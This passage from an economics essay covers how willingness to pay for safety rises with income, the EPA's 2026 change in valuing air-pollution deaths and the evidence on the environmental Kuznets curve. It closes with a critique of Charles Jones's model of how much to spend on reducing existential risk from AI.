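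Comparing workers in more detail gives higher elasticities. Thomas Kniesner, Viscusi and James Ziliak (2010) used repeated interviews with the same American households and estimated the wage premium for danger separately at different points of the wage distribution. They found an elasticity of 2.24 at low incomes, 1.23 at high incomes and 1.44 overall. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn (2004) estimated the value of a statistical life in the United States for every tenth year from 1940 to 1980. The Department of Transportation cites their elasticity as 1.5 to 1.6. *Survival Is a Luxury Good*, a study of Taiwan by James Hammitt and two colleagues, found an elasticity between 2 and 3.

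Poor countries provide a different kind of evidence, because some elasticities give absurd results there, as Hammitt and Lisa Robinson argued in a 2011 paper on transferring values between rich and poor populations. For example, one could apply an American value of $10 million at an income of $60,000 to a country where people earn $1,500 a year.

| Elasticity | Value of a statistical life | Multiple of annual income | Payment to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk |
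|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.58 million | 1,054 | $158 |
| 1 | $250,000 | 167 | $25 |
| 1.5 | $39,500 | 26 | $3.95 |
| 2 | $6,250 | 4 | $0.63 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, people in the poor country would give up more than a tenth of their annual income to avoid a tiny risk. At an elasticity of 2, they would value their lives at about four years' income. That is less than a young adult can expect to earn, which contradicts the theory that people value their lives at no less than their future consumption. Hammitt and Robinson therefore suggested using future income or consumption as a minimum. The argument rules out very low elasticities over large differences in income, but it is little help in estimating what happens when a rich country gets richer.

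### Why comparisons over time give higher values

Costa and Kahn's elasticity is more than twice most estimates from comparing American wage studies. Measurement error may explain part of the gap. Only lasting income should have much effect on what people would pay for safety, but a study that records one year's earnings mixes people who are always well paid with people who had one good year, which pulls the estimated elasticity towards zero. National averages over several decades have much less of this error because individuals' good and bad years cancel out. High earners also tend to work in offices, where fatal accidents are so rare that any wage premium for danger is hard to detect.

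National growth also brings changes that a raise for one worker does not. Americans in 1980 were healthier than in 1940, could expect to live longer and had better pensions, all of which made survival more valuable at any given income. The higher elasticity is the right one for predicting the effects of future growth if economic growth caused these improvements, but it overstates the effect of income if they would have happened anyway. The same problem arises with health spending.

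The transport department chose its compromise of 1.0 partly because it could not tell whether differences between low-paid and high-paid workers show what happens as a whole population gets richer.

### Kaplow's puzzle

The low estimates also conflict with standard theory, as the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow pointed out in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* (2005). Taking percentage changes in Hall and Jones's formula for the value of a year of life gives:

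income elasticity = γ + (yearly consumption ÷ value of a year of life)

The last term is positive, so the elasticity must be greater than γ, the curvature of utility. For example, if γ is 2 and a year of life is worth five times yearly consumption, the elasticity is 2.2. Studies of saving and investment often find a γ of 2 or more, yet when Kaplow wrote, the best-known estimates of the elasticity were around 0.5. As people get richer, the value they place on extra money seems to fall much faster in their investment choices than in their choices between money and safety.

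One possible resolution is that the older elasticity estimates were too low. Kniesner and colleagues presented their results as reconciling theory with evidence. But their overall elasticity of 1.44 fits the formula only if γ is about 1.2, so it is still inconsistent with standard theory and a γ of 2.

Perhaps γ is lower than studies of investment suggest. Raj Chetty argued in 2006 that evidence on working hours points to a γ close to 1. If extra money lost its value quickly, people would cut their hours sharply when their wages rose, and they generally don't. With γ at 1, and a year of life still worth five times consumption, the predicted elasticity is 1.2. This is close to the cross-country estimates and not far below those of Kniesner and colleagues, so a low γ seems the simplest way to reconcile theory and evidence. But a low γ weakens the case that survival is a strong luxury. It also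 weakens Hall and Jones's forecast of rising health spending, which relies on a γ near 2.

Mary Evans and V. Kerry Smith (2010) proposed an explanation that does not change γ. When people's finances change, they may also work more or less, or retire at a different age, and commitments such as a mortgage limit how they can respond. The simple formula changes only income, whereas real data reflect all these adjustments together. The adjustments can explain some of the gap, but including them makes the theory's prediction less definite.

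In 2023, White House budget office guidance allowed agencies to give a dollar less weight the richer the person who receives it, with the weight falling at an elasticity (γ) of 1.4 as income rises. If the value of a statistical life rises with income at the same elasticity, the weighting cancels the difference in willingness to pay, and everyone's life counts equally. *Why Office of Management and Budget’s (OMB’s) Social Welfare Function Is Not* objects that the two would not cancel at the elasticities found in practice. At an elasticity of 0.6, for instance, the weighted value of saving someone with twice the income would be 43 percent lower. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025.

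### What happens to the safety share when incomes double

Suppose people would pay 1 percent of their income for a fixed reduction in risk. The table shows what share they would pay for the same reduction after their incomes doubled.

| Evidence | Income elasticity | Share after incomes double |
|---|---|---|
| Doucouliagos and colleagues, earlier meta-analyses | 0.25 to 0.63 | 0.59% to 0.77% |
| Viscusi and Masterman, United States | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.71% to 0.81% |
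| Viscusi and Masterman, other countries | about 1 | about 1% |
| Kniesner and colleagues, overall | 1.44 | 1.36% |
| Costa and Kahn, 1940 to 1980 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 1.41% to 1.52% |
| Standard theory with γ = 2 | about 2.2 | about 2.3% |

Actual spending can rise faster than the value put on a life, because a higher value also justifies more safety measures. For example, a government might have a list of possible measures that each save one life, with the cheapest costing $1 million, the next $2 million, and so on. At a value of $10 million per life, it adopts ten measures and spends $55 million. If incomes double and the elasticity is 0.55, the value rises to $14.6 million, and the government adopts 14 measures for $105 million. Spending almost doubles, so it barely falls as a share of income even though the elasticity is far below 1.

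That result assumes that safety measures cost the same as before. If their costs double along with wages, only seven of the ten measures cost less than $14.6 million each, and those seven cost $56 million in total. The share of income spent on safety falls by about half, and the richer country saves fewer lives than before. With an elasticity of 1, it would still adopt all ten measures and spend the same share of its income as before. The effect of growth on the price of safety can therefore matter as much as the elasticity.

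### How EPA stopped valuing lives saved by cleaner air

All of this assumes that governments use the value of a statistical life in their decisions. In January 2026, however, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two of the most harmful air pollutants. The agency had previously valued a statistical life at about $11.7 million, according to Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*.

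The change came in the economic analysis for a rule on new gas turbines. EPA (2026) argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air is cleaner and the effects of further reductions are harder to measure. It listed the valuation of deaths and the growth of income among the uncertainties. The agency said it would keep estimating emissions and return to dollar values once it had enough confidence in its models.

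The turbine rule was small, with estimated savings for industry of $34 million to $87 million. The new practice matters much more for rules like the 2024 standard for fine particles, which EPA had expected to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring net health benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA has published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that several scientific panels have approved its methods. They add that the agency still reports costs in dollars, even though costs are uncertain too. This last objection is hard to answer, because uncertainty is a good reason to publish a wide range, but an analysis with dollar figures only for costs will tend to favour weaker rules.

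EPA denies that it now values lives at zero. Its press secretary told KIOS that the agency still considers health effects but no longer assigns them a dollar amount (*The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026). Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), written by lawyers, adds that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, directs EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in dollars. The change therefore affects the agency's priorities and its public case for a rule more than its legal duties.

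EPA has since extended the practice. *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries* (2026), an opinion article in Mother Jones, lists later rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products, and says the agency also leaves out the benefits of cutting nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide and greenhouse gases. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) describes similar omissions for waste incinerators and for plants that sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide, a carcinogen. Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method more than four decades ago, told Newsday that using a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented."

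The Department of Transportation raised the value it puts on a saved life from $13.7 million to $14.2 million in its latest update. The US government now puts a dollar value on preventing a death on the road but not on preventing one from soot, and national income does not explain the difference. Researchers outside EPA still estimate the harm from air pollution in dollars. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the harm from extra air pollution after the repeal of standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

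## Air pollution and the demand for clean air

A worker can turn down a dangerous job, but everyone in a smoky city has to breathe the same air. Clean air is a public good, so how much of it a richer society gets depends on what its government does as well as on what its people want. In this respect, the safety of advanced AI is more like clean air than like workplace safety.

Economists have used pollution readings from cities around the world to look for an environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls as it becomes rich. *Are Environmental Kuznets Curves Misleading Us* describes two dominant explanations of the curve, one of which is that a clean environment is a luxury good. But the curve shows pollution, not spending, and pollution can fall even if people spend the same share of their income on preventing it as they get richer.

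### The original evidence

Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger introduced the curve in 1991, during the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement. Environmentalists feared that economic growth from free trade would make Mexico's air dirtier. Grossman and Krueger replied that several pollutants seemed to peak at about the income Mexico had already reached. *Economic Growth and the Environment* (Grossman and Krueger 1994) extended the analysis to rivers, including their contamination with heavy metals.

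The air data came from a monitoring network sponsored by the World Health Organization and the United Nations. For sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, there were 1,352 annual readings from 239 sites in 42 countries between 1977 and 1988. Grossman and Krueger fitted an equation of this form:

pollution = a·G + b·G² + c·G³ + (the same three terms for income over the previous three years) + features of the site + a time trend

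G is national income per person. The squared and cubed terms allow the curve to bend twice, so when fitted to the data it can show pollution rising, falling or doing both as income grows. The features of the site include the area's population density and whether the site is on the coast.

Sulphur dioxide peaked at an income of about $4,000 per person and smoke at about $6,000, while the total weight of particles in the air fell steadily as income rose. Most of the air and water pollutants studied began to fall before income reached $8,000 per person. These figures are in 1985 dollars, so the equivalents today are about three times as high. Some economists drew strong conclusions from such results. Wilfred Beckerman wrote in 1992 that getting rich was probably the only way for most countries to achieve a decent environment.

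Twelve years of data can't show one country going from poverty to wealth. The curve comes largely from comparing rich countries with poor ones, which also differ in climate, industries and politics.

### Stokey's threshold

In *Are There Limits to Growth?*, Stokey (1998) modeled the curve as the result of sensible choices by a society that is getting richer. Cleaner techniques produce less output. Let y be what the economy could produce per person with the dirtiest technique. If the economy uses a technique z between 0 and 1, people consume y·z and pollution is y·z^β, where β is greater than 1. With β = 3, for example, giving up 10 percent of output cuts pollution by 27 percent.

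In a poor society an extra dollar of consumption is so valuable that people use the dirtiest technique available (z = 1). They would accept even more pollution for more output, but no dirtier technique exists. As income grows, an extra dollar loses value while pollution gets worse, until cleaning up becomes worthwhile. If each unit of pollution does the same harm B, abatement (spending to reduce pollution) begins when:

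βB > u′(y)

u′(y) is the value of an extra dollar of consumption. Below the threshold, society spends nothing on abatement and pollution grows in proportion to income. Above it, standards tighten continually, and whether pollution falls depends on γ, the curvature of utility. The table shows results for this simplified version with β = 3 and units chosen so that the threshold income is 1.

| Potential income | Output given up for abatement (γ = 2) | Pollution (γ = 2) | Pollution (γ = 1) | Pollution (γ = 0.5) |
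|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.71 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1.74 |

Pollution falls only if γ is above 1. The same parameter makes survival a luxury in Hall and Jones's model of health spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a similar mechanism, with the yearly risk of extinction in place of pollution.

The condition also depends on how easily other inputs can replace pollution in production. *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern, 2015) reports a more general result by Roberto Pasten and Eugenio Figueroa that pollution falls with growth when γ is greater than 1/σ, where σ measures how easy this replacement is. In Stokey's model σ is 1. If σ were 0.5, making replacement harder, γ would have to exceed 2.

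Stokey's model explains why a society might do nothing for a long time and then act quickly, but it doesn't match the history of spending well. It predicts that abatement takes up an ever larger share of output, but American spending on pollution control has been only about 1 or 2 percent of output and has not risen steeply. The model also predicts that pollution per dollar of output stays constant until regulation begins, but in the United States it was falling long before total emissions peaked. Stern adds that poor countries do adopt environmental policies, contrary to the assumption that they wait until they reach a certain income.

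### Cheaper abatement instead of stronger demand

Andreoni and Levinson (2001), in *The simple analytics of the environmental Kuznets curve*, get the same curve without assuming that people's priorities change as they get richer. In their model, the curve arises because abatement is cheaper per unit on a large scale. They give the example of sweeping a floor, which takes about as long whether the dust is one centimetre thick or two, so two hours of sweeping the dustier floor removes four times as much dust as one hour of sweeping the other.

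In their basic model, a person with income M spends C on consumption and E on cleaning up. Pollution is:

P = C − C^a × E^b

Suppose pollution equals C − CᵃEᵇ, where C is the pollution that consumption causes, E is the effort spent on cleanup, and CᵃEᵇ is the amount removed. If a + b is greater than 1, doubling both C and E more than doubles the amount removed. Take a = b = 0.75, and suppose a person values a unit of consumption as much as avoiding a unit of pollution. That person does best by spending half their income on cleanup, whatever their income. Pollution is 0.125 at an income of 0.5, peaks at about 0.148 at an income of 0.89, and falls to zero at an income of 2, even though the share of income spent on cleanup stays the same.

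Andreoni and Levinson support their assumption with engineering data from EPA. Removing 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from high-sulphur coal cost 3.2 cents per kilowatt hour at a 25-megawatt boiler, but 0.8 cents at a 1,000-megawatt one. Richer countries tend to have larger power plants and oil refineries. Among American states and industries, larger industries also spent proportionally less on pollution control.

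This is good evidence of economies of scale within a plant, but weaker evidence about whole countries. A country that already has large power plants may have to build more of them as it grows, and each new one needs its own equipment. Scale economies are more plausible for one-time costs, such as setting up a regulator. Some AI safety work also has a one-time cost, since a developer can test a model once and then release it to millions of people.

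Technological progress can produce the curve even without economies of scale. In Brock and Taylor, in *The Green Solow model*, a country spends a constant share of output on abatement, and:

growth of emissions = growth of output − yearly improvement in abatement technology

In the model, poor economies grow quickly while they build up capital, so emissions rise. Growth later slows, and emissions fall once technology improves faster than output grows. For example, with growth of 7 percent and technological improvement of 5 percent, emissions rise by 2 percent a year. If growth then slows to 3 percent, they fall by 2 percent a year. Stern objects that the constant abatement share is unexplained and that poor countries have not consistently grown faster than rich ones. But the model fits the record of modest abatement spending better than Stokey's does. It also implies that if AI speeds up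 growth more than it speeds up safety technology, spending a constant share on safety may no longer be enough.

### How well the curve has held up

*Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson, 2002) repeated Grossman and Krueger's analysis with a corrected version of the same data and ten more years of readings. Some of the original data were poor. Old and corrected sulphur dioxide readings that seemed to come from the same place and year had a correlation of only 0.75, and 76 of the 488 entries in the old smoke data were duplicates.

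| Sulphur dioxide data | Income at which pollution peaks (1985 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Original data | about $4,000 |
| Corrected data, same cities and years | $13,741 |
| Corrected data, all cities and years | $20,081 |

The last peak is higher than the income of any country in the data. In the corrected data, pollution also falls at low incomes before rising, which is nearly the reverse of the original curve. Harbaugh and colleagues tried other reasonable versions of the equation. Most gave a U-shape, but one using the logarithm of pollution peaked at about $3,000. The margins of error were wide enough that pollution could always rise with income or always fall.

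One of their tests shows how hard it is to separate the effect of income from that of everything else that changes over time. When they kept only observations from countries with incomes above $8,000, pollution appeared to rise steadily with income, even though sulphur dioxide was falling in the United States and Canada, which supplied many of these readings. This happened because the equation attributed the decline to the passage of time instead of income. Incomes in rich countries rise over time, so these data cannot show whether higher income or other changes over the same period reduced pollution.

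Harbaugh and colleagues objected to the idea that pollution starts to fall at a predictable income. They did not conclude that growth harms the environment, and they thought it easy to show that pollution can fall while an economy grows. They still found something like the curve for smoke and particles, although the income at the peak varied widely.

Stern reaches a similar conclusion with later data and different methods. He finds that the curve holds for concentrations of particles in the air, but that growth raises emissions of sulphur and carbon at every income level. Sulphur emissions have fallen in many countries because other changes, such as new technology and regulation, outweighed the effect of growth. These changes outweigh it more easily in rich countries, where growth is slow, than in middle-income countries that are growing fast. Stern (2004) also noted that most theoretical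 models can produce the curve under some assumptions, but none makes it inevitable.

Even if the curve relating pollution to income were reliable, it would justify less optimism than its supporters had. Some early studies put the turning point near the world's average income, which suggested that pollution would soon fall everywhere. But most people earn less than the average, because a minority of rich people pull it up. Simulations in the 1990s that assumed the curve was correct still found that global pollution would rise for a long time.

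Carbon dioxide is the clearest exception. In *Economic Growth* (1995), Arrow, Bolin and colleagues argued that the curve applies to pollutants whose harm is local and short-term, not to those whose harm is long-term and widely dispersed. A city that cleans up its smoke gets most of the benefit within a few years, but a country with 1 percent of the world's people that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost and gets perhaps 1 percent of the benefit, much of it decades later. Carbon emissions have since fallen in Britain, the United States and other rich countries, helped by cheap gas and then by cheap wind and solar power. They fell at much higher incomes than those at which the early studies found smoke declining.

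### London after the smog of 1952

London's history shows how deadly air pollution could be before governments acted. Between 5 and 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over the city. Officials first estimated that about 4,000 people had died as a result. Later researchers counted deaths over the following months and estimated up to 12,000.

The government was reluctant to respond. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, suggested a committee partly so that ministers would look busy. The committee, chaired by the engineer Hugh Beaver, reported in 1954 that air pollution cost Britain about £250 million a year, or roughly 1.5 percent of national income. After a backbench member of parliament introduced his own bill, the government produced the Clean Air Act of 1956. It banned dark smoke from chimneys and let local councils create zones where households could burn only smokeless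 fuel. Public money covered most of the cost of converting fireplaces.

Smoke in London fell by well over half by the early 1970s. The act was not the only cause, because smoke had already been declining and many households would have switched to gas and electric heating anyway. Another smog killed hundreds of people in 1962.

Income probably mattered as well as the disaster. London had deadly fogs in 1880 and 1892, when Britons were much poorer, and no comparable law followed. The smog of 1952 may have had such a large effect because, by then, more households could afford other ways to heat their homes and the state could afford to subsidise the switch.

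### China after the monitoring of 2013

China's turning point depended more on information. The US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles in 2008, and they were often much worse than official statements suggested. In January 2013, fine particles at the embassy reached almost 900 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35 times the World Health Organization's daily guideline at the time. That month, the Chinese government began publishing real-time readings from 74 cities.

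In September 2013, China's government announced an action plan that required the region around Beijing to cut fine particles by 25 percent by 2017, with smaller cuts around Shanghai and Guangzhou. The plan restricted coal use and new coal power plants, and made local officials accountable for the results. Beijing's yearly average fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017, though favourable weather accounted for some of the drop. The plan also caused hardship for poor households, as some villages lost their coal stoves in the winter of 2017 before they had a reliable supply of gas.

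The new monitors also made it harder for local officials to hide pollution. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Michael Greenstone and co-authors (2022) compared readings before and after cities switched to automatic monitors that sent data directly to the central government. Reported levels of larger particles rose by about 35 percent, which suggests that local officials had been understating them. Internet searches for face masks and air filters also rose, because better measurement made people want more protection from the same air.

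### Whether later developers act at lower incomes

Income per person was between about $10,000 and $12,000 in 2011 prices in both Britain in 1952 and China in 2013, according to historical estimates. The United States passed its main Clean Air Act in 1970, when its income per person was more than $20,000. By this measure, China acted earlier in its development than the United States did, but not clearly earlier than Britain.

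The answer depends on which law is used. China passed its first national air pollution law in 1987, when it was far poorer, and India passed one in 1981, when its income was under $2,000. But Britain had also regulated some pollution long before 1956. The Alkali Act of 1863 made factories capture 95 percent of their hydrochloric acid gas. The gas was destroying nearby crops and trees, and it was fairly cheap to remove.

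A law is a weak measure of demand for safety, especially if nobody enforces it. Countries that develop later do seem to adopt rules at lower incomes, helped by advantages that come from timing rather than wealth. They can copy other countries' standards and buy equipment that did not exist when Britain was at the same stage of development. They also know more about the harm, since nobody in Victorian London could measure fine particles or estimate how many people they killed.

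### What households pay for clean air and water

Households can't buy cleaner air for their city, so Koichiro Ito and Shuang Zhang's *Willingness to Pay for Clean Air* (2020) uses purchases of home air purifiers to measure what they would pay for it. Simply comparing purifier sales across cities would mislead, because richer cities may be more or less polluted for many reasons. The paper instead relies on an old Chinese policy that provides coal-fired winter heating in cities north of the Huai River but not in those to the south. Cities just north of the river have dirtier air as a result than otherwise similar cities just south of it.

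The study compared how much more buyers on each side of the heating policy's boundary would pay for purifiers that remove particles effectively. Households were willing to pay about $1.34 a year to remove one microgram per cubic metre of particles, and about $33 a year to remove all the extra pollution from the policy. Richer households and those more exposed to information about pollution were willing to pay more.

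The sums are small compared with the harm that particles do to health. One reason is that purifiers clean only indoor air, so the estimate leaves out what people would pay for cleaner outdoor air. Another is that many households knew little about the pollution around them for much of the period from 2006 to 2014, so the estimate reflects what people knew as well as what they wanted. In *From Fog to Smog*, Panle Jia Barwick and co-authors found that after a city joined the new monitoring network, its residents began to avoid going out on polluted days and bought more purifiers.

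Michael Kremer and co-authors measured poorer households' demand for clean water in *Spring Cleaning* (2011), a study of nearly 200 springs in rural Kenya. They randomly chose which springs to seal off from contamination first. Sealing a spring cut faecal contamination there by about two-thirds and diarrhoea among children by about a quarter. Most households could choose between several springs, so the researchers inferred the value they placed on clean water from how much further they would walk to get it. This came to about $3 per household per year, much less than people said in surveys that they would pay. It implies that households valued preventing one child's death at no more than $769.

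Kremer and co-authors point out that such a low figure fits theories in which demand for health rises steeply with income. If Americans with an income of $60,000 value a statistical life at $10 million and these Kenyans have an income of $500, the income elasticity is roughly 2. But it is hard to believe that parents think a child's life is worth only $769, about a year and a half of income. Some parents may not have known how much diarrhoea the water caused. Others may have valued cleaner water but had no time to walk farther for it. Economic growth could ease both problems by paying for schools and giving families more free time, and the measured demand for safety would then rise faster than the underlying preference for it.

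### Votes and surveys

Votes on ballot proposals can show demand for environmental protection that people can only buy collectively. Matthew Kahn and John Matsusaka studied votes on 16 environmental proposals in California in *Demand for Environmental Goods* (1997). Support rose with income around average incomes. At high incomes, it fell for some proposals, so richer voters wanted less of those goods, at least when the government provided them. Support was also lower where more people worked in industries that would bear the cost, such as farming and construction.

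Private substitutes could explain why support falls at the highest incomes, since a family with a large garden gains less from a new public park. But the votes do not prove this, because wealthy areas also differ from others in their politics and occupations.

Surveys give a low income elasticity. The earlier figure of 0.59 comes from a meta-analysis by Moritz Drupp and co-authors, which covers ecosystem services such as those of forests and wetlands.

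In the simplified version of Stokey's model, the income elasticity of willingness to pay for a small reduction in pollution equals γ, and pollution falls only if γ is above 1. Taken at face value, the survey estimate of 0.59 means that pollution would keep rising with income unless abatement became cheaper. The estimate may be too low for deadly smoke, since people might value a lower risk of dying differently from a restored wetland. Still, it gives some reason to think that falling abatement costs did more than luxury demand to clean the air in rich countries.

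### When demand led to cleaner air

Air quality improved most reliably where people could see the harm and the benefits of cleaning up were local, as with London's smoke. Carbon dioxide meets neither condition. It also helped when remedies were cheap, whether they involved large-scale equipment or a switch to gas. When remedies are expensive, even a rich and worried public may get little protection.

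Measurement can partly compensate when harm is hard to see. Beijing residents could see smog, but they could not tell by looking how dangerous it was or whether officials were reporting pollution honestly. Like smog, AI incidents may prompt public funding, though some dangerous capabilities would go unnoticed until someone tested for them.

People who want cleaner air also need a government that can act on that demand. In Harbaugh and colleagues' data, each extra point on a ten-point index of democracy was associated with about 3 micrograms per cubic metre less sulphur dioxide, compared with an average of 49. Torras and Boyce (1998) argue that the distribution of power links income to pollution, because those who suffer from pollution often have less influence than those who profit from it. They found that literacy and political rights had especially strong effects in poor countries. China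 cleaned up its air quickly without democracy, but its central government had direct readings from the monitors and power over the careers of local officials.

Enforcement can vary widely even at one level of income, as it did in India. In *Environmental Regulations, Air and Water Pollution, and Infant Mortality in India* (2014), Michael Greenstone and Rema Hanna found that the country's air rules, including a requirement for catalytic converters in new cars, substantially reduced pollution, while its water rules had no measurable benefit. They attribute the difference mainly to stronger public demand for clean air, which the press and the Supreme Court helped turn into enforcement.

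## Charles Jones's estimate of how much to spend against AI extinction risk

Health spending, wages in dangerous jobs and purchases of air purifiers show what people have paid for safety. No comparable record exists for extinction caused by AI, so the economist Charles Jones calculated what people should be willing to pay to prevent it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats extinction as a risk of death for everyone now alive and values each life saved at about $10 million, the figure US agencies use. His main case gives no weight to future generations, yet he finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified.

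### The Covid comparison

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans stayed home, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

In 2020, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that society would have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid Covid, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right response to the pandemic.

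Two economists who discussed Jones's paper doubted the parallel with Covid. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari points out that Covid was clearly killing people and that the costs of responding were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) adds that people who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, whereas someone who pays to prevent extinction protects everyone equally. What people gave up for Covid may therefore overstate what they would give up for AI safety.

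Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). This is a single payment to protect all of a person's remaining years, and spread over two decades it comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year. But that is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, which no available measure can do. How much to spend therefore also depends on how much the money would lower the risk.

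### The model

In Jones's model, society has an income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a single period, which lasts ten years in the main case, AI either kills everyone or never threatens extinction again. Society chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, δ(x) is the risk of extinction, V is the value of the life people would have after surviving, and β discounts it because it comes later. The best choice satisfies:

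s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

In Jones's formula, the share of income spent on safety divided by the share consumed equals the effectiveness of safety spending times the risk times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones takes 0.01 as a low guess. He takes 1 percent for the risk. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption, which is about 180 with $10 million per life and consumption of $56,000 per person. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8 percent.

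For more exact results he needs a curve that relates spending to risk. In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, and each further year's GDP removes half of what is left:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

One year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones sets γ, the curvature of utility, at 2.

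In this main case, the model's optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows the results when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
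| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some concern for future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Recommended spending is lower than in the main case when safety work is either less or more effective. Less effective work isn't worth spending much on. If the work is very effective, a modest budget removes most of the removable risk, so spending more would achieve little.

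Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing the assumptions at random from wide ranges. For example, the initial risk varied from 0 to 2 percent and the removable share from 0 to 100 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8 percent.

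The 33.1 percent depends on ranges that Jones chose with little evidence, so it would be a mistake to read it as the probability that safety spending is pointless.

### When spending nothing is right

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar of safety work is worth less than a dollar of consumption. In Jones's approximation, this happens when:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger comes, and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. In the main case these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, and their product is 3, so spending is worthwhile. If safety work were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the right amount would be zero. The same is true if the initial risk were 0.1 percent.

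So optimal spending in the model can be zero even when the risk is serious, if money can't reduce it. It is also zero when the risk is small enough.

### Yearly and total spending

The 15.8 percent figure conflicts with how much people in the model would be willing to pay. In the main case, they would pay at most 60 percent of one year's GDP to eliminate all of the removable risk. But the recommended spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or 158 percent of a year's GDP, to eliminate two-thirds of that risk.

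Ten years of this spending would cost about $134,000 per person, but the resulting reduction in the risk of death, a third of a percentage point, is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The likely cause is that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but compares it with a decade of spending as though the decade were a single year. This overstates the return on safety spending by a factor of ten. With the units corrected, the first dollar of safety spending in the main case returns only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. The rough figure of 1.8 percent becomes about 0.2 percent of GDP a year. The model's published answers then apply to risks ten times as large, so 8.3 percent of GDP is the best amount for an extinction risk of 5 percent within the decade, and 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent.

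Spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile after the correction. Jones's August 2025 slides repeat the original figures but end with a more modest claim, that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify. If the United States spent that much every year for ten years, the total would be $1 trillion. At $10 million per life, that would be worth it if it lowered every American's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. Safety work would have to be between two and three times as effective as Jones assumed in his main case, which is quite possible because he had no data on effectiveness.

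### What happens when income doubles

Jones does not ask how the best share would change if today's income were higher, but his approximation makes it possible to work this out. The figures below are calculations from his formula, not results he published. The approximation is:

share of GDP to spend ≈ WTP − 1/(ξ × T × y)

The first term is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk. The second term is larger when safety work is less effective. With an initial risk of 0.5 percent, the first term is 30 percent and the second is 20 percent. Subtracting the second from the first gives spending of 10 percent of GDP, fairly close to the 8.3 percent from the full model. With the units corrected, the same numbers correspond to a risk of 5 percent.

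If income doubles, the first term stays at 30 percent of GDP with an income elasticity of willingness to pay of 1, falls to 21 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and rises to 42 percent with an elasticity of 1.5. The second term depends on the price of safety work. If the price stays the same, a given project costs half as large a share of GDP, so the term halves to 10 percent. If the price rises in line with GDP, the term stays at 20 percent.

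| Income elasticity | First term after income doubles | Share to spend, price unchanged | Share to spend, price rises with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 11% | 1% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 32% | 22% |

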